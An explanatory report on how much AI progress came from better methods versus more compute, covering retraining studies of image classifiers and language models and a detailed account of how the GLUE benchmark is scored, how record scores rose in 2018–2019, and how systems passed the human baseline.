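Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied this measure to AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the wave of interest in neural networks. They set the target at AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, trained later networks from published code, and counted the FLOP each one used before it matched AlexNet. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which corresponds to a halving about every 16 months. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. At its original rate, hardware would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period.

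The gain came from fewer epochs and less computation per epoch, in proportions that differed between networks. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 2.6 times as much computation per epoch as AlexNet but 11 times fewer epochs, so it was 4.3 times as efficient overall. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 network behind the 44-fold figure, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half the computation per epoch. Hernandez and Brown credit several design changes, such as connections that let information skip layers, and an automated search for good architectures, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

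The figure of 44 depends on some small decisions. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but had reached 78.8%, almost its final accuracy, after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The training schedule made a bigger difference. At first, many of the later networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, just after the program cut the learning rate to a tenth. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, the networks often reached the target with two to four times less compute, although their final accuracy hardly changed. The true gain is probably still large, within a small factor of 44, but the halving time of 16 months is only approximate.

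On Hernandez and Brown's figures, AI developers gained far more from larger training runs than from more efficient ones between 2012 and 2018. OpenAI had estimated that the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold over that period. The compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiply the two and conclude that the largest experiments in 2018 had 7.5 million times as much effective compute (the compute needed to match them with 2012 methods) as those in 2012. They call this estimate speculative because it applies a result about image classifiers to systems that play games or process language.

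### Estimates from many published models

Retraining old networks is expensive, and the result describes only one level of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results. Most papers did not report their training compute, so they estimated it from the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of epochs. The core of their model is a quantity *C*, the logarithm of the effective compute behind a network:

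*C* = *a* + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

where *a* is a constant. A similar expression describes effective data, and the model turns the two into a predicted accuracy between 0 and 1. The two coefficients in the formula make the exchange rate easy to see. Waiting a year adds 0.159 to *C*, and multiplying the compute by *e*, about 2.7, adds 0.154. A year of research was therefore worth as much as 2.8 times the compute.

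This implies that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on resampled versions of their data, the average was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval is very wide, ranging from an eightfold improvement each year to one of about 40%. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months is well inside it. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of progress and warn that their data cannot show whether the pace changed.

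Their model can also estimate how much of a rise in accuracy came from better methods, more compute and more data. The answer depends on the order in which these changes are made, so the researchers averaged over every possible order, a technique called the Shapley value. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, better methods account for 65% of the gain and more compute for 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and more recent network, methods account for 42%, compute for 44% and additional data for 15%. The share from methods is smaller in the second comparison, which extends to a time of larger compute budgets.

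*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to several hundred published results from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, this amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while the compute developers used grew by a factor of about 10 million.

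Both estimates are hard to interpret because they rest on results that developers chose to produce. Newer models tend to have both better methods and larger budgets, so a statistical model can easily misattribute the effect of one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could lower the estimate for language models by about a factor of ten.

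### What an old target leaves out

Measuring progress against a fixed target leaves out gains in capability. AlexNet mattered because no earlier system had classified images so well, but the 44-fold gain is measured only from AlexNet onward. It excludes both the work that made AlexNet possible and anything later networks can do that AlexNet could not. A classifier trained to AlexNet's level with a forty-fourth of the compute still misclassifies about a fifth of images, even with five guesses for each.

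Hernandez and Brown raise this objection themselves and accept it. They believe that efficiency often improves faster before a system first reaches a new ability than afterwards. They estimate that DQN, an earlier program that learned to play video games, would have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute to match AlphaGo, the first program to beat top human players at Go. Nobody has run that experiment, so no study of retrained networks includes the gain. They conclude that their figure may "strongly underestimate algorithmic progress" in image classification. They suggest plotting the old method's performance against compute and extending the curve to estimate how much compute it would have needed to reach the new level.

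Erdil and Besiroglu used their model to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell, and found that the rate depended heavily on the accuracy chosen. The required compute halved every 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, every 6.7 months for 80%, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months for 88%, which was close to the best networks of the time. They argue that progress looks slow with a low target because old methods can reach it with somewhat more compute, and fast with a high target because old methods could hardly reach it.

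Hernandez and Brown had the same concern and checked a second target, the accuracy of ResNet-50. The compute needed to reach it halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. The two findings are compatible because the analyses cover different periods. Hernandez and Brown start counting when a network first reaches the target, and from then on the pace was similar at both levels of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu also count the years before, when no network could reach the target and the compute needed can only be estimated from their model.

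That makes the results for high targets hard to use. A halving every 0.67 months would cut the required compute by a factor of about 250,000 in a year. No developer could have noticed such a saving, because nobody would have paid for the run at the start of that year. Hernandez and Brown also anticipated this, writing that some such comparisons would give an astronomical number without much meaning. The objection that an old target understates progress is correct, but the available corrections extend curves well beyond the data and do not give a dependable alternative figure.

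### Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

All these estimates express progress as a single number, which implies that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, described by Erdil and Besiroglu, gave an early reason to doubt this. Karpathy replaced a neural network from 1989 with a Transformer, a modern design, small enough to use the same amount of compute, and it performed badly. Evidently, a method that is better in large training runs can be worse in small ones.

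Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption for language models. They describe a new method by its compute-equivalent gain *f*(*C*), where *C* now stands for the actual compute of a training run. If the old method needs compute *C* to reach some performance, the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*). The gain is the same at every scale if *f* is constant, but larger developers benefit more if *f* grows with *C*.

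The researchers began with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid the improvements of the past decade one at a time. Most of these improvements had each saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes they tested made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before Transformers appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap, and combining the gains claimed in individual papers overstates progress. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain at this scale was about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

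Next, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute typically used to train a notable model in 2023, gave a 352-fold reduction. By contrast, improvements to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tried.

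A second change became more valuable with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger network and more training text, and in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that it allocated too little compute to the text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting the rule contributed a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. All the other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the factors for all the changes gives about 3,360, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times larger. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360 on a logarithmic scale.

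Ho and colleagues had tested this possibility by fitting versions of their model in which newer methods gained more from additional compute or data, and found the effect negligible. The experiments are better evidence on whether the effect exists, because Gundlach and colleagues controlled what changed from one network to the next, which nobody can do with published results. The size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain, because their largest network had 29 million weights and the factor of 352 comes from extending a curve far beyond that. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could shrink the gap, since few researchers tried to scale LSTMs up, and that they ran no experiments on the choice of training data.

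If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of what looks like progress comes from larger compute budgets. Budgets for notable models grew about fourfold each year, and each increase widened the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, even in years when nobody improved the Transformer. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline architecture. Their example is a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers throughout.

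Small developers would also have gained much less than the headline figures suggest. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods yielded a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware under Moore's law. They infer that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could also slow progress in methods.

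*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another possible reason for it. In the usual model, capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. The paper considers an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the developer has more compute. However, developers may have chosen research that led to methods suited to large runs because they expected their budgets to keep growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for methods that work better at a small scale. In that case, a limit on compute would slow progress less than the historical record implies.

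The record also ends in 2023 and covers only the compute used in pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Since then, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) that this change was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute. Each answer also takes considerably more compute, so measuring only training compute would include the improvement but leave out some of the compute needed to achieve it.

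## How the GLUE score is built and how it rose

As with the training-time curve, it is unclear how much of the gain in GLUE scores came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. GLUE also combines nine very different tasks into one score, so a large improvement on one task can raise it as much as a small improvement on all of them.

### The nine tasks

Wang and colleagues built GLUE from existing English datasets that researchers accepted as challenging. Each item is a sentence or a pair of sentences, and the system has to choose a label or, in one task, give a number. Several tasks test whether one sentence entails another, meaning that someone who accepts the first can conclude that the second is true. The examples in the table illustrate the format and do not come from the datasets.

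| Task | What the system has to decide | Example | Training items | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | "Which book did you read it?" → no | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "A slow and joyless film." → negative | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | "Shares fell 3% on Monday." / "The stock lost 3% Monday." → yes | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
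| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | "How do I learn to swim?" / "What is the best way to learn swimming?" → yes | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | "A dog runs on a beach." / "A dog plays on the sand." → about 4 | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it or do neither? | "The last train left at noon." / "A train left at three." → contradiction | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy |
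| QNLI | Does a sentence from Wikipedia answer the question? | "When did the bridge open?" / "The bridge is 300 metres long." → no | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | "Ana Ruiz, who won the race in 2004, has retired." / "Ana Ruiz won a race." → yes | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence entail a version with a noun in place of the pronoun? | "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big." / "The box was too big." → no | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

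Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that it finds:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

On QQP, a system that always answered "no" would be about 63% accurate, because about 63% of the pairs are not duplicates, but its F1 would be zero. The Matthews correlation compares yes-or-no answers with the correct ones on a scale from −1 to 1, where uninformed guessing gets 0. For the similarity ratings in STS-B, Pearson's correlation measures how closely the system's ratings and the human ones fit a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their order. GLUE multiplies all these measures by 100.

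The tasks' scales start at different points, since guessing scores about 0 on CoLA, 33 on MNLI and 50 on RTE. A program that ignored the text and gave the best fixed answer for each task would have a GLUE score of about 40, so the useful part of the scale is much shorter than 100 points.

To get a score, developers run their system on the test items and upload its answers to the GLUE website. Wang and colleagues allowed each user two submissions a day, to keep developers from fitting their systems to the test by trial and error. The correct answers for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI had never been published. The answers for the other five tasks were already public in some form, so Wang and colleagues relied on developers not to use them. For everyday comparisons, developers use a separate development set with public answers.

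The website also reports results on a diagnostic set, which does not count towards the GLUE score. It contains 1,100 entailment items that Wang and colleagues made by editing real sentences, each to test a particular feature of language. In one pair, which tests double negation, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the reverse. Results are given on a correlation scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect system scores 100, and the best of their first systems scored 28.

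### From nine scores to one

The GLUE score is the plain average of the nine task scores:

*GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9*

If a task has two metrics, GLUE averages those first. The table shows this calculation for three systems: the best baseline from Wang and colleagues' paper; BERT, a Google language network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*; and MT-DNN, which Microsoft researchers built on top of BERT. The figures for BERT and MT-DNN come from the GLUE leaderboard of 25 February 2019, as reproduced in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019).

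| Task | Best first baseline | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 81.2 | 87.35 | 89.65 |
| QQP | 73.7 | 80.7 | 81.15 |
| STS-B | 73.25 | 87.05 | 89.15 |
| MNLI | 74.3 | 86.3 | 86.35 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Sum | 630.25 | 724.7 | 744.0 |
| GLUE score (sum / 9) | 70.0 | 80.5 | 82.7 |

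A point gained on any task adds a ninth of a point to the GLUE score, however many test items the task has. One more correct answer on WNLI raises the task score by 0.68 points and the GLUE score by 0.08. The same gain takes about 137 more correct answers on MNLI, and would take about 2,700 on QQP if accuracy were its only metric.

MT-DNN's lead over BERT shows the effect. It scored 2.2 points higher overall, and more than half of that lead came from RTE, where it scored 11.3 points higher. On MNLI, which has the largest training set of the nine tasks, the two systems scored almost the same.

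GLUE's creators released a harder successor in 2019 and again weighted the tasks equally. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues explain that they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently. Weighting GLUE's tasks by their number of test items would have been worse, because QQP would make up 92% of the score and the benchmark would mostly measure how well a system spots duplicate questions.

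### The record scores of 2018 and 2019

The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 to 88.5 in little more than a year. The table lists the main systems along the way. An ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained networks.

| Date | System | Developer | GLUE score | Text used for pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BiLSTM with ELMo and attention | GLUE's creators | 70.0 | Billion Word Benchmark (for ELMo) |
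| 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 72.8 | 0.8 billion words |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 80.5 | 3.3 billion words (about 16 GB) |
| February 2019 | MT-DNN | Microsoft | 82.7 | Same as BERT |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet (ensemble) | Carnegie Mellon and Google | 88.4 | 126 GB |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa (ensemble) | Facebook and University of Washington | 88.5 | 160 GB |

Reported starting scores differ slightly. Wang and colleagues give 70.0 for their best baseline in the paper's results, but a picture of the leaderboard in the same paper shows 68.9 for a system of that design, and by February 2019 the leaderboard showed 70.5. These differences are small next to the later gains, but they slightly change any estimate of how much of a gap a system has closed.

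XLNet scored above 87.1, the estimated score for non-expert people, and 5.7 points above MT-DNN's February score. About half of that 5.7-point gain came from WNLI, which has 146 test items.

#### How WNLI moved the score

WNLI is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles in which a single word or phrase determines what a pronoun refers to. In the example about the cup and the box, replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer. Until early 2019, no system had beaten 65.1%, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. Devlin and colleagues submitted that answer for every item in BERT's entry. This gave BERT 1.3 points of its 7.7-point lead over GPT, because OpenAI had submitted GPT's own predictions, which were right 53.4% of the time. Devlin and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left WNLI out of the averages in their main comparison.

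XLNet's entry scored 90.4% on WNLI, or 132 correct answers instead of 95. Those 37 items added 2.8 points to the GLUE score. Developers had found a better way to present the task, which Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) describe in *RoBERTa*, the paper on Facebook's improved version of BERT. They found GLUE's sentence pairs hard to learn from, so they used a version of the data that marks the pronoun and the noun it refers to. A separate program then picked out other nouns in the sentence, and they trained the network to prefer the correct one. This method could use fewer than half of the training examples, but RoBERTa still got 89.0% right. Choosing the right noun is what the original puzzle asks for, so the gain reflects real progress, but only on one narrow task, and it makes the overall curve look as if performance across the board had improved twice as much as it did.

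#### How QNLI became easier

Developers also changed how their systems approached QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. A flaw in the first version of the dataset allowed an easier approach. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft had their network compare the candidate sentences for each question and rank the correct one highest. With the same pre-trained BERT network, accuracy on the development set rose from 90.5% to 96.1%. GLUE's organisers released a corrected dataset, on which the lead of Microsoft's MT-DNN over BERT shrank from 6.9 points to 0.5.

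Later teams went back to ranking, with candidates taken from the training set. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the test set this way, compared with 94.7% on the development set, where it judged each pair separately. Liu and colleagues at Facebook write that ranking makes the task much simpler and that the results are not directly comparable to BERT's. If ranking accounts for the whole difference, it adds about half a point to the GLUE score. The curve combines results from two versions of the dataset and two ways of doing the task, which weakens the assumption that it measures the same thing at every date.

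#### Small leads at the top

RoBERTa took the lead from XLNet by 0.1 points, less than the value of two WNLI answers, although XLNet got two more WNLI answers right. WNLI's 146 test items are too few to separate scores this close. At 90% accuracy, chance in the choice of items gives the WNLI score a standard error of about 2.5 points, equivalent to about 0.3 points on the GLUE score.

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 28 October 2019 a new XLNet ensemble was ahead of RoBERTa on all nine tasks. The task scores imply an overall lead of about one point, roughly two-thirds of which comes from WNLI and CoLA, two of the tasks with the fewest test items.

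### What pre-training changed

Wang and colleagues' first baselines used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and learned the tasks mainly from GLUE's labelled examples. The best of them also used ELMo, a separate network already trained on a large body of text, to turn words into numbers that reflect their context. Without ELMo or training on several tasks at once, the baselines scored only about 64.

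With GPT and BERT, developers went further and pre-trained the entire network on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned all of its weights on each task. Pre-training needs no human labels because the answers are already in the text. BERT's training program selects 15% of the words (or parts of words) at random, hides most of them, and has the network predict the originals from the text on both sides. GPT predicts each word only from the words before it. In a second pre-training task, BERT predicts whether one passage followed another in the original text.

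Fine-tuning then requires only one new layer for each task and brief training. Devlin and colleagues say that anyone with the pre-trained network can reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on a single Cloud TPU. Pre-training the larger version of BERT took four days on 64 TPU chips.

This arrangement suits GLUE because several of its tasks have little training data. RTE has only 2,500 labelled examples, too few for a network to learn English from, but a pre-trained network has already learned much of what it needs. CoLA contributed the most to the 10.5-point rise from the first baseline to BERT. BERT scored 27 points higher on that task, which added three points to the GLUE score. Pre-training probably helped because predicting billions of missing words exposes a network to a lot of grammatical English.

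### Method and scale in BERT's gains

Devlin and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments in which they changed one part of BERT and retrained it. They also trained a smaller network, BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights, about as many as GPT. BERT-Large, the version that scored 80.5, has 340 million.

GPT averaged 75.1 on the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI, BERT-Base 79.6 and BERT-Large 82.1. These averages use only one metric for some tasks, so they differ from official GLUE scores. By these averages, 4.5 points of BERT-Large's 7.0-point lead over GPT came without a larger network, and tripling the size added the other 2.5.

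The first figure still reflects scale as well as method, because BERT-Base learned from four times as much text as GPT, in batches four times as large. To isolate the effect of method, Devlin and colleagues trained versions of BERT-Base on identical data. The full version averaged 88.1 on the development sets of the four GLUE tasks they tested. Removing the task of judging whether passages belong together lowered the average to 87.0, and also limiting the model to reading from left to right, like GPT, lowered it to 84.0. The two changes in method were therefore worth about four points, which supports Devlin and colleagues' view that they explain most of BERT-Base's advantage over GPT.

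Reading only left to right lowered scores unevenly across tasks. Three-quarters of the drop in the average came from MRPC, where the score fell by nine points on a development set of about 400 items. The score fell by 1.8 points on MNLI and by half a point on SST-2.

Network size had a more consistent effect. Going from three layers to 24, with wider layers and the same training method, raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.6% on MNLI, from 79.8% to 87.8% on MRPC and from 88.4% to 93.7% on SST-2. MRPC has only about 3,700 training examples, and Devlin and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had not convincingly shown that very large networks help with such small tasks. The benefit depends on pre-training, since a network of this size would be unlikely to learn good weights from so few labelled examples.

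### What RoBERTa added to BERT

Facebook's researchers kept the architecture of BERT-Large almost unchanged but trained it differently, so their results show how much the training mattered. The table gives accuracy on two development sets. The number of sequences is the batch size multiplied by the number of training steps, and each sequence is up to 512 tokens of text.

| Training | Text | Sequences processed | MNLI | SST-2 |
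|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 13–16 GB | 256 million | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa's training procedure | 16 GB | about 800 million | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| With more text | 160 GB | about 800 million | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| With longer training | 160 GB | about 2.4 billion | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| With still longer training | 160 GB | about 4 billion | 90.2 | 96.4 |

Two-thirds of the 3.6-point gain on MNLI came in the first step, before Liu and colleagues added more training text. They present this as evidence for their design choices, which included larger batches and dropping BERT's second pre-training task. But the step combined this better procedure with considerably more computation. The network processed about three times as many sequences as BERT had, and most of them were longer, because BERT had trained on short sequences for 90% of its steps.

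Smaller experiments by Facebook's team suggest that computation accounted for much of the gain. The team tested the design choices one at a time on networks the size of BERT-Base, with a similar amount of training for each. No change raised MNLI accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Dropping the second pre-training task helped slightly, whereas Devlin and colleagues had found that it hurt. Facebook's team suspects that the earlier experiment removed the task but kept feeding the network paired passages, which were no longer needed.

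Training on ten times as much text for the same number of steps raised the MNLI score by only 0.3 points. Training five times as long on that text raised it by another 0.9. The researchers concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". They also questioned how much recent progress came from new architectures and pre-training tasks, compared with "more mundane details" such as the amount of data and the length of training.

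The training used a lot of computing power for the time. Liu and colleagues ran 1,024 V100 GPUs for about a day, or roughly 25,000 GPU-hours, to complete the first 100,000 steps. At that rate, the full 500,000 steps would have taken more than 120,000 GPU-hours. The DAWNBench record for training an image classifier, set two months earlier on the same type of GPU, took 5.8 GPU-hours.

### XLNet as a test of a new method

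XLNet is a better test of method because its developers first trained it on BERT's data with BERT's settings. XLNet predicts words in varying orders, so it can use context from both sides without treating the missing words as independent. If "New" and "York" are both missing from "New York is a city", BERT predicts each separately, while XLNet can predict "New" first and then use it to predict "York".

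Yang and colleagues compared XLNet with the best of three versions of BERT on every GLUE task except WNLI. BERT's development scores average 85.3 and XLNet's average 87.0, with more than half of the gain coming from RTE. When they trained XLNet on about eight times as much text, with much larger batches, its average rose to 89.2. By these figures, the new method added 1.7 points and the larger training run added 2.2.

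The larger run used 512 TPU chips for five and a half days, about 11 times as many chip-days as BERT-Large. The split between method and scale is approximate because the researchers also adopted some of RoBERTa's settings for the final version. Still, like the other experiments, it suggests that better methods produced real gains and that developers achieved gains of similar size by scaling up training.

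### Training on several tasks and combining networks

Developers also raised GLUE scores by training models further after pre-training. Microsoft's researchers built MT-DNN by training BERT on all nine GLUE tasks together, with most layers shared and a separate output layer for each type of task. They then fine-tuned it on each task individually. Without that last step, MT-DNN scored 81.7, so joint training accounts for 1.2 points of its 2.2-point lead over BERT and fine-tuning for the rest.

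Joint training helped most on RTE because the task closely resembles MNLI, which has more than 150 times as many training examples. Other teams also used MNLI to help with RTE. RoBERTa's developers trained on one task at a time, but for RTE, MRPC and STS-B they started from a network they had fine-tuned on MNLI. GLUE's creators had hoped to encourage this kind of sharing between tasks.

*Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) added distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce other networks' predictions as well as the correct labels. The improvements were again larger on tasks with less training data. Because the GLUE score weights tasks equally, such improvements are especially valuable for climbing the leaderboard.

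The mid-2019 leaders were ensembles, whereas BERT's entry used a single network for each task. RoBERTa's entry combined five to seven networks per task. Networks trained from different random starting points make partly different mistakes, so combining their predictions cancels some of the errors. The published results for RoBERTa and XLNet don't show how much this alone raised their GLUE scores. On SQuAD, a separate question-answering benchmark, Devlin and colleagues raised BERT's development F1 from 90.9 to 91.8 by combining seven networks. A similar gain on GLUE from combining networks alone would be larger than most of the differences between the top entries in 2019.

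### From GLUE to harder tests

In *SuperGLUE*, Wang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the original GLUE was "no longer a suitable metric" for progress towards general language understanding. They attributed recent systems' success to more computing power, larger networks and more data, along with better architectures and fuller use of context. They also noted that the leading score on the diagnostic set was still only 42. That was roughly two points above BERT's score of about 40, while the GLUE score had risen by eight.

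Developers continued to combine new methods with larger training runs. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced Google's T5, which treats every task as producing text, so the same network can write a label, a translation or a summary. The researchers compared pre-training methods, datasets and other choices across dozens of tasks, then used what they learned to train at a larger scale on a new collection of web text.

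*DeBERTa* (2020) shows that method still mattered. Its network, from Microsoft, represents a word's meaning and position separately. A version comparable to RoBERTa scored 0.9 points higher on MNLI with half the training data. The developers then scaled the design up to 1.5 billion weights, more than four times as many as RoBERTa.

By then developers were advertising their systems with a different benchmark. The abstracts of the BERT and MT-DNN papers report a GLUE score, while DeBERTa's reports its SuperGLUE score and its position on that leaderboard in January 2021. GLUE was no longer useful for ranking the strongest systems, but it is still practical for comparing small networks or fine-tuning methods, because its data are public, its tasks are short, and a researcher who starts from a pre-trained network can fine-tune it in hours.

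## The human baseline and what passing it meant

The human score of 87.1 that AI systems passed in mid-2019 comes from *Human vs. Muppet*, a study by Nangia and Bowman (2019) at New York University. Other researchers had already tested people on some of GLUE's datasets, but in different ways. Nangia and Bowman used one procedure for all nine tasks so they could average the results and compare them with the systems' scores.

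### How people took the test

Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts through an online work platform. For each task, a worker read short instructions and practised on 20 examples from the development set, with a button that revealed the correct answers. Anyone who got at least 65% right could continue to the test. This threshold filtered out few people, because workers could look at the answers and then change their own. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 for the test.

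The workers then labelled 500 randomly chosen test items per task, or 145 for WNLI, whose test set is only slightly larger than that. Five people labelled each item, and Nangia and Bowman took the majority answer, or the average for the similarity ratings in STS-B. GLUE's organisers scored the results privately because the website accepts only complete sets of answers.

The score of 87.1 is therefore a five-person panel's, and a typical individual would probably do worse, because voting cancels some mistakes. But Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative, because the panel's members were beginners and people could do better with more training. On CoLA, the grammar task, the panel scored 66.4, while a panel of linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3 on a sample of 200 items. Using the students' score there would raise the human average to 87.6.

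### People and systems task by task

The table compares the panel with three systems. For tasks with two metrics, it shows their average. The scores for people, BERT and the May 2019 version of Microsoft's MT-DNN come from Nangia and Bowman. The scores for Google's T5 come from *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, a web page by one of MT-DNN's developers.

| Task | People | BERT | MT-DNN, May 2019 | T5 |
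|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | 70.8 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 97.1 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 87.35 | 89.65 | 90.55 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 80.7 | 81.15 | 82.5 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 87.05 | 89.25 | 92.3 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.65 | 91.85 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 92.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 93.2 |
| GLUE score | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

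People outscored BERT by 6.6 points, and about six of those came from WNLI and RTE, the two tasks with the fewest training examples. On the other seven tasks, the differences nearly cancelled out. T5 later outscored people by 2.7 points overall but still scored slightly lower on five of the nine tasks. Half of its lead came from QQP, which tests whether a model can spot duplicate questions on Quora.

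The human score on QQP is hard to interpret because Nangia and Bowman did not have the guidelines behind Quora's labels and could not work out simple rules that matched them. In their sample, Quora labelled "which countries offer Indian students free education" and "which European countries offer them mostly free university education" as different questions. It labelled how to know if you are in love and how to know if you are in love or just attracted to someone as the same question. A system can learn such labelling habits from 364,000 training examples, but a person can hardly learn them from 20.

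To see how much unclear instructions mattered, Nangia and Bowman looked only at items on which all five workers agreed. People scored 93.7 on these and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. On QQP, BERT's lead shrank from about 11 points to 3.5. This supports their view that vague task definitions lowered human scores, although the selection also favours people, who are more likely to be right when they all agree.

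#### BERT with fewer examples

Nangia and Bowman also limited the number of labelled examples used to train BERT. With at most 5,000 per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 75.8. With 1,000 it was 70.7, and with 500 it was 68.5, slightly below the best baseline in the original GLUE paper. On MNLI, BERT scored about 62 with 500 examples and 86 with the full training set. With only 1,000 examples, it no longer outscored people on QQP and MRPC. Its QNLI score fell much less, perhaps because the text for that task comes from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pre-training data.

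People who had practised on 20 examples scored almost 19 points higher than BERT did with 500. This shows that BERT came close to people only where it had many labelled examples of the exact task. It doesn't cleanly compare learning speed, because the workers had a lifetime of experience with English and BERT had pre-trained on 3.3 billion words.

### How the target moved

Nangia and Bowman's estimate also changes the claim in the AI Index's 2018 report that the best system had closed about half the gap to people. Shoham and colleagues had assumed a human score of about 90. Starting from the first baseline of 70.0, BERT's 80.5 gives

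*(80.5 − 70.0) / (90 − 70.0) = 53%*

With the measured human score, the share becomes

*(80.5 − 70.0) / (87.1 − 70.0) = 61%*

The estimate of progress rises by eight percentage points although the systems are the same. The choice of target also affects when systems overtook people. With a target of 90, T5 would still have fallen just short. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) reports that by May 2021 several systems had passed that mark too, led by Microsoft's DeBERTa with 90.8, and that people ranked 16th on the GLUE leaderboard.

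### The crossing of June 2019

On 6 June 2019, a new version of MT-DNN scored 87.6 on GLUE, half a point above the human baseline. The next-best system scored 86.3. Microsoft called the result "a milestone toward the goal of understanding natural language" and attributed the latest improvement mainly to a new method for WNLI.

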